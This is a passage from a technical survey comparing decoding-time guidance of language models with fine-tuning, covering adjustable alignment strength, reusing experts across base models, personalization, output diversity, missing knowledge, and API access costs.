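| | Router | 64.8 | 9.8 | 21.6 |

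The fixed weight made Qwen worse at everything, including mathematics. The router recovered the mathematics performance but still left the AlpacaEval score 12 points below the unguided model's. Guidance can therefore make a model's output worse on other tasks, as narrow fine-tuning does, although people often present it as a way to avoid that damage. Guidance leaves the original weights unchanged, so a user can undo the damage by turning it off, but has to notice the problem first.

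Fine-tuned models can have adjustable strength too. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes decoding-time realignment, or DeRa, which imitates DPO training at different strengths without repeating it. DeRa mixes the logits of the model before and after DPO. The reason it works is the formula for the optimum. If training with KL penalty λ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\lambda}$, up to a constant, then

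$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-w}\; \pi_{\text{DPO}}^{\,w} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{w r/\lambda}$$

which is the result of training with a penalty of λ/w. With w = 0.5 the penalty doubles, and with w = 2 it halves. The equation is exact for whole responses and approximate when the decoder mixes token by token. DeRa has to run two models of full size, so it is itself a form of guided decoding, and an expensive one.

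*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) avoids the second model by training only about 2% of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B and leaving the upper layers unchanged. A setting chosen at generation time controls how strongly the new training applies. In a small test, a 1.5B Qwen model solved 12 of 32 mathematics problems with the setting at 0, 17 at 0.5, 15 at 1 and 13 at 1.5. The model had trained on these same 32 problems, so the results show only that the setting has an effect. Still, adjustable strength alone is no longer a reason to choose guidance over fine-tuning.

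### Moving an expert to another base model

Fine-tuned weights are specific to one model, so when a better base model appears, the developer has to repeat the training, though the preference data can be reused. An expert can sometimes be reused with a new base model, depending on how it was trained. Controlled Decoding's value model predicts how one particular base model will finish a text, and Rashid and colleagues point out that a new base model therefore requires new samples and retraining. Experts trained only on preference data, such as GenARM's, aren't tied to one base model in this way.

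An expert must share a vocabulary with the base model, so in practice the two usually come from the same model family. Rai and colleagues trained one expert for Llama and another for Qwen. Their router, trained with small base models, also worked with much larger ones.

An expert from one model family can guide a model from another, but decoding is slow. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes the logits of models with different vocabularies to make a base model safer. Its standard setting takes 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as unguided decoding. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it increased the time for a response from 3.3 seconds to 16.9. A faster setting takes about twice as long as unguided decoding and keeps roughly 80% of the safety. At these speeds, reusing an expert saves a training run, but the extra computation during decoding soon outweighs that saving. Reuse therefore makes most sense for a model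 that few people use or that somebody will soon replace.

### Many users with different preferences

Guidance works for a service whose users have a handful of different aims, since one copy of the base model can serve everyone while the scores differ. Shen and colleagues trained one expert for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. By varying how much each expert counted, they got a better trade-off between the two than the methods they compared against, including ones that train the base model. But every expert adds a pass per token, and training one for each of a million users is impractical.

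*Rethinking Personalized Generation* uses a single small expert for all users. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, processes the request, a profile of the user's past writing and the response so far, and the expert takes as input the last-layer vectors that summarise them. The expert has 2.8 million parameters, so running it adds almost no computation. It learns from 64 sampled responses to each prompt, each labelled by how many words it shares with what the user actually wrote.

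When choosing among finished drafts, an 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on the task outperformed a 30-million-parameter version of the small expert on all nine datasets, but the smaller model achieved between 45% and 94% of the larger model's gain.

The expert can also guide a single response. Where the base model is uncertain, the decoder computes which change to the current vector would raise the expert's score, converts that change into a bonus for each token, and adds it to the logits. On short texts and long answers, the result was about as good as the best of two to four drafts, and on explanations of recommendations it was about as good as the best of one or two. Results varied a lot between datasets. On tweets, guidance beat the best of 64 drafts, with a word-overlap score of 0.426 against 0.412, but on news headlines it did worse than a single draft, at 0.136 against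 0.144. Some of these differences may come from how tokens were chosen rather than from the expert, because the guided decoder always took the top token and the drafts were sampled at temperature 1.

One check in the paper suggests that the expert does little to personalize the text. On the recommendation datasets, swapping one user's fitted parameters or examples for another's changed the score by at most 0.0008, both for this expert and for the trained methods that fit each user separately. The personalization seems to have come from the user's profile, which was already in the prompt when the base model wrote the drafts. The expert helped identify which draft resembled the kind of text people write for that task. Similarly, Rezk and colleagues found that putting examples of a user's past work in the prompt beat every guided method on larger base models. Prompting is therefore probably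 the better first thing to try for personalized output.

### Diversity

Guidance and reinforcement learning both aim for the same reweighted distribution, and in theory their outputs would be equally varied if both reached it at the same strength. Reinforcement learning has a reputation for making a model's answers more alike, and papers on guidance often claim that it preserves more variety. Any difference comes from how each method falls short of the target distribution.

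Rashid and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and measured how much the responses overlapped, on a scale from 0 (no shared wording) to 1 (identical text).

| Method | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| DPO (trained) | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| PPO (trained) | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| FaRMA | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| CARDS | 0.49 | 0.86 |

They describe FaRMA as the most diverse of these methods, but this is true only on HH-RLHF. Its replies there vary even more than the unguided model's, which is odd for a method meant to concentrate on good answers and may be because its replies are longer. CARDS gave nearly the same reply ten times. In the 2024 paper, PARGS and DPO were about equally varied on UltraFeedback, at 0.203 and 0.206. Shen and colleagues found DPO the least diverse method in their comparison and LLMdoctor much more diverse. Diversity varies more among guided methods than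 between guidance and training, so a developer who cares about it has to measure it for the particular method.

### Behaviour that needs new knowledge

Guidance works worst when the base model lacks the knowledge a question requires. Suppose the answer to a question has changed, and the new answer barely appears in the base model's training data. The base model gives the right surname a probability of 0.001 and the outdated one 0.5, while a language-model expert trained on recent news gives them 0.9 and 0.05. At β = 1, multiplying the probabilities gives weights of 0.0009 and 0.025, so between the two the decoder picks the right name 3% of the time. At β = 3 it picks the right name 92% of the time, but the expert then also determines nearly all the other tokens. Raising β doesn't help if the right name isn't on the shortlist.

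The expert therefore has to contain the knowledge and be accurate enough to rely on for the answer. In *TARo*'s tests with Llama, the expert alone solved 47% of the mathematics problems and the base model solved 32%. The guided model solved 54%, and much of that probably came from what the expert could already do. Qwen's expert was far weaker than its base model, and guidance added only 4 points.

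Fine-tuning doesn't have this limit because it changes the base model's probabilities, but a short run on preference data isn't a reliable way to teach facts either. If the missing knowledge fits in a document, putting the document in the prompt is simpler than guidance or fine-tuning.

### Access and current use

Anyone who has a model's weights can read its logits and choose the next token, so guidance works with any open-weight model. A commercial interface must return the probabilities of enough candidate tokens at each step and be able to continue a half-written response. Liu, Han and colleagues got five candidates from GPT-3.5, which would be very few to choose from when generating prose.

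Guidance is awkward even with an interface that meets both conditions, because the expert runs on the user's side and every token needs its own request. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token response, the user would send 500 requests containing about 625,000 tokens. Without a discount for repeated text, that could cost hundreds of times as much as one ordinary request. Methods that read the base model's internal vectors, such as the personal expert in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* or SyRuP, need still more access. A fine-tuning service that a provider runs on its own machines requires neither this access nor a separate request for each token.

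The provider itself faces none of these obstacles. In Kuaishou's live trial, the same company ran both the recommender and the expert that guided it. However, the recommender's outputs were very short, which made it unusually well suited to guidance.
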